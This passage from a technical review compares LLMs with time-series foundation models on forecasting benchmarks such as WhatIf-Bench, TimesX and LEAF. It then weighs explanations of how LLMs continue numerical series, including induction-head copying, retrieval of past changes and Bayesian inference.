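Liu and colleagues did not test a simple program that reads the same fields, shifts the TSFM's forecast and clips it to the stated range. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the agent's success required an LLM.

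### What-if questions on simulated systems

Planners often want to know how a quantity would respond if they changed something. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 such tasks, built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains up to 64 events, during which one to five covariates move away from their usual values and the target series responds. The model receives the covariates' future values and forecasts the target through one more event.

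The simulators supply the normal course of each series, and Ashok and colleagues add the effects of events with formulas of their own, so they know the right answer for any setting. In one set of traffic tasks, the covariate is the time gap that drivers keep to the car in front. If an event multiplies the gap by f, where f is at least 2, the flow of vehicles becomes

flow = usual flow × 2.2 / f^1.5.

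Suppose the usual flow is 400 vehicles and the history contains events with f = 2 and f = 4, which cut the flow to 311 and 110 respectively. A "Replay" task repeats a past event, such as f = 4, and the answer is again 110. A "Novel" task goes beyond any past event, for example to f = 6, where the answer is 60. Copying the closest past event would give 110, and a straight line through the two known points would give −91.

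The LLMs received the data as tables with names such as "covariate_1", so they couldn't use knowledge of roads or power grids. The benchmark's skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Linear regression and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, predicted the target at each step from the covariates alone.

| Model | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
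|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| t0-gamma (TSFM) | 64.5% | 77.3% | about 44% |
| TimesFM-3 (TSFM) | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% |
| TS-ICL (TSFM) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The approximate figures, calculated from the other published scores, suggest that the best TSFMs were about level with Gemini on Novel tasks and that only Claude was clearly ahead.

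Every model did much worse on Novel tasks. XGBoost can hardly predict values outside the range it has seen, and a straight-line fit is inaccurate when the true relationship is curved. The LLMs and TSFMs did better, but only when the task was simple. With one covariate, both LLMs had a skill of 75% on Novel tasks. With five covariates changing together, Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, below t0-gamma's 27%. More examples helped Claude, whose skill on Novel tasks rose from 24% with one past event to 58% with 64.

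The scoring was slightly unfair to the LLMs. The main measure covers a range of quantiles for the TSFMs but only the median for the LLMs, because asking the LLMs for many quantiles led to formatting errors. On an error measure that uses the median for every model, t0-gamma's skill was 58.4%, and Claude's lead grew from 8 points to 14. But Claude took four and a half minutes per forecast, while t0-gamma took less than 0.05 seconds.

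### Why LLMs lead here and trail on history alone

Claude Opus 4.8 came first on WhatIf-Bench and last on history-only GIFT-Eval-CTX, so differences between the tests must explain its rankings. Reasoning effort is not the main difference, because Claude still had a skill of 70.3% on WhatIf-Bench at medium effort, the setting used in GIFT-Eval-CTX.

The most likely reason is that a WhatIf-Bench prompt contains what the model needs to work out the answer. It lists what will change and shows how the target responded to earlier changes, so the model can look up a matching event or infer a rule. In a hard history-only case, the prompt may not include whatever makes the future unusual. The model then has to estimate the most sensible continuation of a noisy series, which TSFMs are trained to do.

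The scores for the four simulators fit this explanation. XGBoost ignores the target's own recent values, so its score roughly measures how much the covariates explain by themselves.

| Model | Data centres | Road traffic | Power grids | Water networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 63.9% | 21.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1% | 88.1% | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 83.7% | 52.4% | 52.0% |
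| t0-gamma | 58.6% | 74.6% | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| TS-ICL | 61.1% | 77.0% | 54.2% | 42.1% |

The better LLM beat the best TSFM by 11 to 14 points in data centres and road traffic, where the covariates explained a lot. The two were level on power grids, and t0-gamma beat both LLMs on water networks, where the covariates alone explained almost nothing. The LLMs clearly did better against the TSFMs where the covariates explained more, but four simulators are too few to prove a general relationship.

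Claude's 88% on simulated traffic is weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads, because the simulation covers a single crossing with the same demand schedule every day for 30 days, and the effects follow exact formulas. Frozen LLMs did far worse on real traffic counts, although those tests used older models and much shorter histories.

The format of the answer probably matters too. GIFT-Eval-CTX requires a bare list of a given length, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never got the length right for long forecasts. In WhatIf-Bench, the model receives a table of future timestamps and writes each value next to its timestamp, so it doesn't have to keep count. Claude failed to give a complete forecast in fewer than 0.05% of tasks there, with horizons of up to 864 steps and up to ten attempts per task. Running the history-only test with timestamps would show how much of the LLMs' deficit comes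 from counting, and removing the covariates from WhatIf-Bench would test the main explanation directly.

### Context in ordinary text

Structured fields and tables of covariates simplify what a human forecaster reads. Much of the work on forecasting with text builds on Context is Key, a benchmark by Andrew Williams and colleagues whose text supplies information missing from the history. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 71 tasks from seven domains, with five versions of each task. The score is a form of CRPS that gives more weight to the part of the forecast the text is about. Fourteen tasks also set explicit numerical limits, and the score penalises forecasts that break them.

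LLMs do very well on Context is Key, but its text is unusually helpful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* that people wrote the text for the benchmark, often so precisely that following the instructions nearly solves the task. Their benchmark, TimesX, pairs real text with 190 real series of weekly Google searches, daily commodity prices and exchange rates. The text covers dates, holidays, related series and news events announced before the forecast begins.

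The ranking of the three methods reversed between Context is Key and TimesX. On Context is Key, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the text was far more accurate than TimesFM-2.5 without it, and having Gemini edit TimesFM's forecast with code was more accurate still. On TimesX, TimesFM-2.5 had a relative MASE of 0.645 (lower is better), Gemini 0.650 and the code-editing method 0.713. GPT-4o scored 0.643, so LLMs with real text were about as accurate as a good TSFM without any.

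Most of the text's benefit came from dates and holidays. Gemini scored 0.787 with only a general description of the series. Adding dates and holidays lowered this to 0.670, and also adding news and related series lowered it to 0.650. News without the related series gave no further gain. Dates are easy to include, so results from the undated prompts of GIFT-Eval-CTX may well understate what an LLM can do with a history.

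TimesX also measures contamination. On 120 series of search data, Gemini had a lower error than TimesFM-2.5 before Gemini's knowledge cutoff in June 2024 (0.514 against 0.563) and a higher one after it (0.594 against 0.573). A comparison using only the earlier data would have wrongly ranked Gemini above TimesFM-2.5. DeepSeek-V3's error rose by 12% at the same point, while the two TSFMs' rose by less than 2%.

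Smaller LLMs can fail completely at this task. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open models Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 26B with real context on 14 datasets, and they had relative MASEs of 8.5 and 10.0. Forecasting zero every time scored 4.6, and Chronos-2 scored 0.73. Errors this large suggest that the models sometimes got the scale wrong or produced unusable output, so the results are weak evidence of how well an LLM can weigh news against numbers.

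### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (Wang, Cheng and Liu, 2025) tested one of them, DeepSeek-R1, on ten datasets. The prompt contained the raw values with timestamps and a description of the data, and the model usually had to forecast 96 values from the previous 96.

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest squared error on five datasets, ahead of six neural networks trained on the target data, two LLMs with trained adapters, and LLMTime. On hourly transformer data, its error was 5.4, compared with 6.8 for the next-best model. It did poorly on patients' vital signs during surgery, where its error was 79, compared with 51 for PatchTST.

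The study doesn't show that reasoning caused the good results, because it didn't test the same model without reasoning. The timestamps and descriptions could explain much of the advantage over LLMTime. On wind data, removing the timestamps doubled the error, and removing the description raised it by 44%. None of the baselines was a TSFM. Several datasets had also been public for years, so DeepSeek-R1 may have seen them in training.

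Some more direct evidence comes from within the study, where Wang and colleagues ran the model three times on each sample and the runs with longer reasoning tended to have the lowest errors. Forecasting in several rounds, each building on the previous one, worked best up to 96 steps. Beyond that, errors built up from round to round, and a single answer in which the model reviewed its own work did better.

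Other studies found no benefit from reasoning on similar tasks. Park and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made its forecasts worse. In an early experiment on TimesX, Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on series from after January 2025 and found no clear advantage.

Reasoning has helped more when the prompt contains a relationship to work out. On WhatIf-Bench, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill from 58.2% to 70.0%, though Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about two points. Claude Opus 5 also forecast glucose better at a higher reasoning setting when it had records of meals and activity. Past values alone may offer less to reason about, and a long analysis can lead a model to mistake noise for a pattern.

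### Combining an LLM with a TSFM

Having an LLM correct a TSFM's forecast using real text has often made the forecast worse. The aim is to combine the LLM's ability to read with the TSFM's greater skill at continuing a series. On TimesX, all three ways of letting Gemini revise TimesFM-2.5's forecast scored worse (0.653 to 0.720) than the unrevised forecast (0.645). When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.6 revise forecasts from Chronos-2, the error fell by 6% on US shares but rose by 10% on a transport dataset and 12% on retail sales.

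MoiraiAgent's edits worked on GIFT-Eval-CTX because the description specified exactly where and by how much to change the forecast. News stories lack these details, so the LLM has to guess, and it tends to change forecasts that were already good. On a small subset of TimesX, Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini one earlier case with its outcome and the explicit option of leaving the forecast unchanged. This reduced the error of its revisions from 0.782 to 0.707, below TimesFM-2.5's 0.750.

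Averaging the forecasts of TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini worked best in the full TimesX test, with a score of 0.619, better than either model alone. Averaging TimesFM-2.5 with another TSFM, Moirai-2, gave a worse score of 0.668, so averaging any two models isn't enough to get the same gain. Gemini had information that TimesFM-2.5 lacked, and it probably made different mistakes.

An LLM can also choose among forecasts that a TSFM generates instead of writing its own. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the TSFM generates several continuations for the next stretch of the series, and the LLM ranks them by how well they fit the text. The TSFM extends the promising ones to the end of the horizon, and the LLM scores each complete forecast from 0 to 9. Nguyen and colleagues report consistent improvements over the TSFM alone on Context is Key. Because the LLM only selects forecasts, it can't distort them,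 but it also can't choose a future that the TSFM never generates, such as the effect of a road closure unlike anything in the history.

Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, weight each forecast by its past reliability. Their system starts with a forecast from a TSFM or a purpose-written program, then has an LLM make two more using a dated record of events. One sketches the overall shape before filling in values, and the other goes step by step. The system tests all three on earlier parts of the data and combines them with weights inversely proportional to their error variances. It also multiplies the weight of the numerical forecast by four. If the three forecasts for one hour are 400, 300 and 320 vehicles, and their past errors were equally large, the result is (4 × 400 + 300 + 320) / 6 = 370. (The full method also takes account of how errors at different steps are related.)

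Das and colleagues tested this on LEAF, a benchmark with event records and data from after September 2025, later than the LLMs' training cutoffs. The table gives the MAE in °C for weather and the average percentage error for the other series.

| Method | Weather, 72 hours | Electricity, 72 hours | Shares, 3 days | Commodities, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.66 | 6.2% | 2.05% | 2.63% |
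| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with events | 3.70 | 16.5% | 2.49% | 2.62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with events | 3.07 | 6.9% | 2.15% | 2.57% |
| MoiraiAgent, history only | 2.63 | 5.7% | 1.98% | 2.54% |
| Nexus with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.97 | 5.3% | 1.96% | 2.49% |

Even with the event record, both LLMs alone were less accurate than Chronos-2 on weather, electricity and shares. With Gemini as its LLM, Nexus beat Chronos-2 on all four, by 26% on weather and 14% on electricity. The gains on prices are much smaller, and the comparison leaves out a forecast of no change, the obvious baseline for prices. Nexus also adjusts its prompts using earlier data from the target domain, which a frozen LLM with a single prompt does not do.

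Das and colleagues left out newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, because their training data overlap the test period.

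## Explanations of why text training carries over to numbers

Researchers have proposed five main explanations of how LLMs continue a series of numbers: a preference for simple rules, copying of earlier patterns, arithmetic on retrieved values, approximate Bayesian inference, and recall of training data. Copying has the most direct evidence, because LLMs become much worse at continuing repeated sequences when researchers switch off the parts that copy. But copying can't produce a value that the history doesn't contain. A 2026 study of LLaMA 3.1 found signs that the model can also retrieve an earlier change and add it to the latest value.

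All of these explanations except recall assume that text teaches a model to use what came earlier in a sequence. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that any training data in which earlier context helps to predict what comes next will teach some form of in-context learning. Text has many such dependencies. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to connect "it" with the trophy. They count extrapolating a time series as one form of in-context learning, but they support their claim with an argument rather than an experiment. The claim also implies that text isn't the only data that could teach this ability, since time series have such dependencies too.

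### A preference for simple rules

The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 fit infinitely many rules, but most people would continue with 25 because squaring is the simplest. Gruver and colleagues suggest that LLMs forecast well because they have a similar preference, and they tested this on GPT-3:

1. They generated a series from x + cos(x) and added random noise.
2. They gave the first 140 steps to a program that searches for formulas, using operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and exponential.
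3. They took five of the program's formulas, from short to very long, and measured the likelihood that GPT-3 assigned to each one's output.

The shortest formula was a straight line, x + 0.365, which doesn't follow the wave, and the longest was a fraction with many nested sines and cosines. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to formulas that balanced a close fit with simplicity.

This is weaker evidence of a preference for short formulas than it seems. A very long formula tends to follow the noise and extrapolate badly, so any good forecaster would give the formula's output a low probability, with or without such a preference. The test also doesn't show that GPT-3 had found the true rule, a line plus a single cosine, because none of the five formulas had that form.

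GPT-3's failures are also hard to explain by the length of the rule. Exponential growth needs only one multiplication per step, yet it was among the harder patterns for GPT-3. A line plus a cosine was also hard, but a line times a sine, a formula of about the same length, was easy. If GPT-3 is biased toward simple rules, "simple" must mean easy for the network to compute.

Gruver and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could assign a high likelihood to the line plus a cosine and still fail to generate it, because a very likely continuation may not be typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but 100 tosses almost never come out that way.

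### Copying what came next

LLMs tend to repeat themselves, which is a nuisance in prose but useful for a series with a regular cycle. The best-studied mechanism for this is the induction head. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two of them work together:

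1. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it.
2. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier token that came after a copy of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next.

After "A B … A", the model predicts B. This rule works for any tokens, including digits. Suppose a series repeats 31, 52, 48, and the prompt ends "31,52,48,31,52,", with one token for each digit and comma. The next token should be 4. Earlier commas came before 5, 4, 3 and 5, so matching only the final comma would favour 5. Matching the last two tokens, "2,", gives 4. A model that forecasts written numbers this way therefore has to match more than one token.

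Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also have approximate induction heads, which accept similar tokens as matches, and that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 models and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as only correlational.

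#### Switching off induction heads in real LLMs

Later experiments provide causal evidence from larger models. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models on random tokens arranged in repeating blocks. The same token could be followed by different tokens in different blocks. For instance, c is followed by a in "b c a" but by b in "c b a". Similarly, in traffic data, a count of 300 vehicles at seven o'clock may be followed by a rush hour on Monday but not on Sunday.

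The models learned to predict these sequences, and some induction heads learned to choose the successor from the right kind of block. Switching off all induction heads reduced the accuracy of the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance. It also made the 3-billion-parameter model much less accurate, though still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

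Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, asked larger LLMs to repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing solved examples. The table shows how often a model that had recalled one letter next recalled the letter that followed it in the list.

| Model | All heads active | 50 induction heads off | 50 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
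| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Switching off many heads of any kind can damage a model, so the effect of removing induction heads has to be compared with that of removing random heads. The difference is clear in the instruction-tuned models but less so in the base models. With only 25 heads off, base Llama scored 0.54 without induction heads and 0.46 without random heads.

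Induction heads are also only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found that removing the small neural network that works alongside the attention heads in the top induction head's layer hurt copying at least as much as removing that head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that copying is more complex in larger models than in the two-layer networks where researchers first explained it.

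Some in-context learning doesn't seem to depend on copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models whose training did not reward them for predicting tokens that an induction circuit could predict. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but still learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

#### Smoothed copying

Copying a single match gives one answer, but many series are random, and a good forecast then needs a range of probabilities. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can average over many partial matches. It gives each earlier moment a weight of

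e^(β × number of matching states),

where β sets how strongly the circuit favours close matches. The probability of a state is the share of the total weight belonging to moments that came just before that state.

Suppose the next traffic state depends on the last two hours, e^β is 5, and the history contains ten earlier moments:

| Match with the last two hours | Weight of each moment | What came next |
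|---|---|---|
| Both states | 25 | Jammed once |
| One state | 5 | Slow three times, jammed once |
| Neither state | 1 | Clear four times, slow once |

"Jammed" has a weight of 25 + 5 = 30, "slow" has 15 + 1 = 16 and "clear" has 4. The total is 50, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. An exact-match rule would assign a jam a probability of 1 based on a single case. As β grows, the circuit approaches that rule.

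D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random sequences of five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The trained networks had attention patterns like those of the proposed circuit and came close to the best possible predictions. A fixed marker at the start of the sequence provided a second kind of smoothing, which worked like adding a small constant to every count so that no symbol had zero probability.

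This could explain how LLaMA-2 learned the probabilities of random Markov chains, which it couldn't have done by copying a single match. But the result only shows what a transformer can learn when it is trained on exactly this task, as these small networks were. An LLM trained on text may not have learned the same thing.

*Density estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence from real LLMs. The researchers gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn independently from one distribution, then recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next number. With more numbers, the predicted distribution moved from almost flat towards the true one.

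Kernel density estimation, which adds up small bumps, could closely imitate LLaMA-2's predictions. Liu and colleagues chose the bumps' width and shape separately for each prompt length, which made a good fit easier but did not guarantee one. The same method could not imitate a simple histogram-based estimator. In a test with a narrow bell curve, the best-fitting bumps had sharper peaks and longer tails than a bell curve, so exact repeats got the most weight and distant numbers still got some.

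Liu and colleagues propose that LLMs have "dispersive" induction heads, which raise the probability of both exact repeats of earlier numbers and numbers similar to them. They did not identify such a head in any of the models.

### Adding a retrieved change

Copying fails on a series with a trend, because the next value may be higher than any so far. The series 10, 30, 20, 16, 36, 26, 22 has a three-step cycle and rises by 6 with each cycle. The next value is 42, which hasn't occurred before, but the changes between values repeat: +20, −10, −4, +20, −10, −4. A model that retrieves the next change, +20, and adds it to 22 gets the right answer.

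Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, looked for this mechanism in a real LLM. Each of their sequences has 29 numbers, all different. The first part is a random walk, and the second repeats its changes at a new level. One sequence, shortened here, is

403, 405, 400, …, 411, 417, 409, …, 436, 438, 433, …, 444, 450.

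The last change is +6. The earlier +6, from 411 to 417, was followed by −8, so the next number is 450 − 8 = 442.

Over 10,000 sequences, LLaMA's MAE was 4.27 and its R², the share of the variation in the answers that its predictions explained, was 0.996. Chowdhury and colleagues call this strong performance, but repeating the last number shown would do almost as well. The changes range from 1 to 9 in size, so this rule would have an MAE of 5 if all sizes are equally common. Its R² would be about 0.9996, higher than LLaMA's, if the final numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 999. LLaMA may have found the pattern in many sequences and missed badly in others, but these averages don't show how often it succeeded.

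#### Evidence from inside the model

Tests of the mechanism are more informative. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained linear probes on LLaMA's activations. From about the eighth of 32 layers, a probe could read the needed change, −8, at the position of the earlier 409 with an R² above 0.8, but probes at the end of the sequence could not. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A network with random weights can also hold a lot of readable information about digits.

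Chowdhury and colleagues next used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. The second run's input was a sequence of only 100s. They inserted the activations from the position of 409, along with the final token's "query", which determines what the attention heads attend to. This made 92, or 100 − 8, clearly more likely. The effect was concentrated at that position and appeared from about layer 14 onward. They show the size of the effect only in a graph.

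The patching result rules out the possibility that the model solved the task by adding a constant. The second part of each sequence is the first part shifted by a constant, 33 in the example, so the model could have added 33 to 409, but that method would not produce 92 in a sequence of 100s. However, the experiment supplied both the query and the change, so it shows that LLaMA can use a stored change but not whether it can find the right one unaided.

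Another test measured which positions the most influential attention heads drew on. The top five included the positions that the proposed mechanism needs: the last two numbers, the start of the repeated part, the earlier number reached by the matching change of +6, and the number after it, reached by a change of −8.

Finally, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of 417 and 409. Keys are the labels that attention uses to find a position. If the model relied only on keys, it should then have retrieved +6 instead of −8 and answered 456 instead of 442. The swap made 456 more likely and 442 less likely, but 442 remained the more likely answer. The keys therefore influence the choice but don't fully determine it.

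These patching tests used 100 sequences that LLaMA had predicted exactly, so they describe only how it makes correct predictions. LLaMA 3.1 represents every whole number up to 999 as a single token, but LLMTime with LLaMA-2 uses one token per digit. Going from 100 to 92 would then require the mechanism to change several tokens consistently. Nobody has yet shown that the same circuit works with separate digits or noisy measurements.

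### Approximate Bayesian inference

According to the Bayesian explanation, training gives an LLM a range of possible processes that could have produced a sequence, with a starting probability for each. The prompt then makes some processes more likely and others less so. The forecast averages over all of them:

P(next value | history) = Σ P(next value | process) × P(process | history).

Suppose a road is equally likely to be a quiet one that jams on 10% of mornings or a busy one that jams on 50%. It jams on the first three mornings and is clear on the fourth. The probability of that sequence is 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the quiet road and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for the busy one. The probability that the road is busy is therefore 98.6%, and the probability of a jam on the fifth morning is 0.986 × 0.5 + 0.014 × 0.1 = 0.49.

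A preference for simple rules is a special case of the Bayesian account, in which simple processes have higher starting probabilities. The account also fits the finding that LLMs start with an almost flat distribution and narrow it as they read more numbers. It is compatible with copying because it describes what the model's output should be, not how the network computes it. In D'Angelo and colleagues' simplest task, adding a constant to the counts gives exactly the best Bayesian forecast.

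Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the theory. Suppose a model is given 50 tosses of a coin and then generates 25 more. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the model's probability of heads, averaged over many such runs, should be the same for toss 76 as for toss 51. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian forecaster must have it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

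On coin-like data with 50 observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more values, but GPT-4 failed in two of three settings. Failures were more common when models generated 100 values. With 100 observations from a bell curve and 50 generated values, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

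This conclusion is a little too strong for long runs, because small mistakes can add up even in a good approximation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%. The test also doesn't apply directly to most time series, in which order matters. But the failures on short runs of bell-curve data are a problem for the theory. They also matter in practice for methods such as LLMTime, which feed the model's own output back into it, because that output can shift the forecast even though it adds no information.

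### Recall of training data

An LLM may also continue a series because that series was in its training data. GPT-4o could reproduce many past stock-index values almost exactly, so recall clearly happens. But Gruver and colleagues argue that recall is unlikely for most benchmark series, because models memorise text mainly when it appears many times, and few datasets are repeated that often.

Recall of training data can raise a benchmark score, but it can't be the general explanation, because accuracy would then collapse on new data. GPT-3 still did well on series from after its training cutoff, and LLaMA-2 did well on newly generated Markov chains.

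An LLM may have learned from text that traffic peaks in the morning or that shops are busy in December. This kind of memory is harder to rule out than memory of a specific series. It could help with a new series if the prompt includes dates or a description of the data, but it can't help with an unlabelled random sequence.

### Comparing the predictions

| Explanation | New data | Trend plus season | Slight noise | Induction heads switched off |
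|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Works | Works | Little effect | No clear prediction |
| Copying values | Works if the values repeat | Fails | Harms exact matching more than approximate matching | Fails |
| Adding retrieved changes | Works if the changes repeat | Works | Harmful if the noise is large relative to the changes | Probably fails |
| Bayesian inference | Works if training covered such processes | Works on the same condition | Slightly wider forecasts | No clear prediction |
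| Recall | Fails | Works only on memorised series | Unclear | Unclear |

Series that combine a trend with a seasonal pattern are the clearest problem for the explanation that models copy earlier values. GPT-3 only sometimes generated such a series correctly and GPT-4 did so more consistently, but neither could have done it by repeating earlier numbers. Retrieving the changes between earlier numbers would work. It would also explain GPT-3's mixed results if its version of the circuit was unreliable, although nobody has looked for the circuit in GPT-3.

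Explanations based on simple rules or Bayesian inference do not easily account for the effect of noise. Adding a tiny amount of noise to mathematical curves greatly increased GPT-4's errors, but it should hardly affect a forecaster that has found the underlying rule. Exact copying of digits explains the failure better, because noise changes the digits, so they no longer match earlier ones exactly. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that LLMs can also tolerate some inexact matches, but their experiment tested only predictions of the next number, and errors can build up over a longer forecast.

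Saanum and colleagues studied induction heads using random tokens, and Bajaj and colleagues used words and letters. Neither study switched off induction heads while an LLM was forecasting a numerical series. The case that LLMs forecast by copying therefore relies on causal evidence from other tasks and on similarities in behaviour.

Smoothed copying and adding retrieved changes together explain more of the observations than any single account, but they don't explain every success of current models. On WhatIf-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often predicted effects outside the range of the examples in the prompt. These models can reason in writing before they answer, so they may have worked out a formula step by step, which a circuit that produces the next token directly would not need to do.

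### An experiment to separate copying from rule learning

A decisive test would need a case in which copying and the true rule give different answers. The logistic map, y = 3.9x(1 − x), can provide one. The prompt would list many separate pairs of x and y, but none with x between 0.35 and 0.65, and the model would have to give y for x = 0.50.

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Copy y from the closest pair | 0.887 |
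| Average y over similar pairs | 0.887 or less |
| Add the change from the closest pair | 0.737 or 1.037 |
| Apply the true rule | 0.975 |

The curve peaks inside the gap, so no y in the prompt is higher than 0.887, and no weighted average of those y values can reach 0.975. A model that consistently answered close to 0.975 would have done more than copy or average. It might have fitted a smooth curve instead of finding the exact formula, but that would still be a form of rule learning. The test should use many curves with random coefficients, because a model could recognise the logistic map from textbooks. It should also require an immediate answer, so the model can't solve for the formula in writing.

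Researchers could then repeat the test with about 50 induction heads switched off, and again with 50 random heads switched off, using a repeating series as a control. If switching off the induction heads stopped the model from continuing the repeating series but its answer stayed close to 0.975, the model would have a way of learning rules that doesn't depend on those heads. If the model lost both abilities only when the induction heads were off, rule learning would depend at least partly on the copying circuit.
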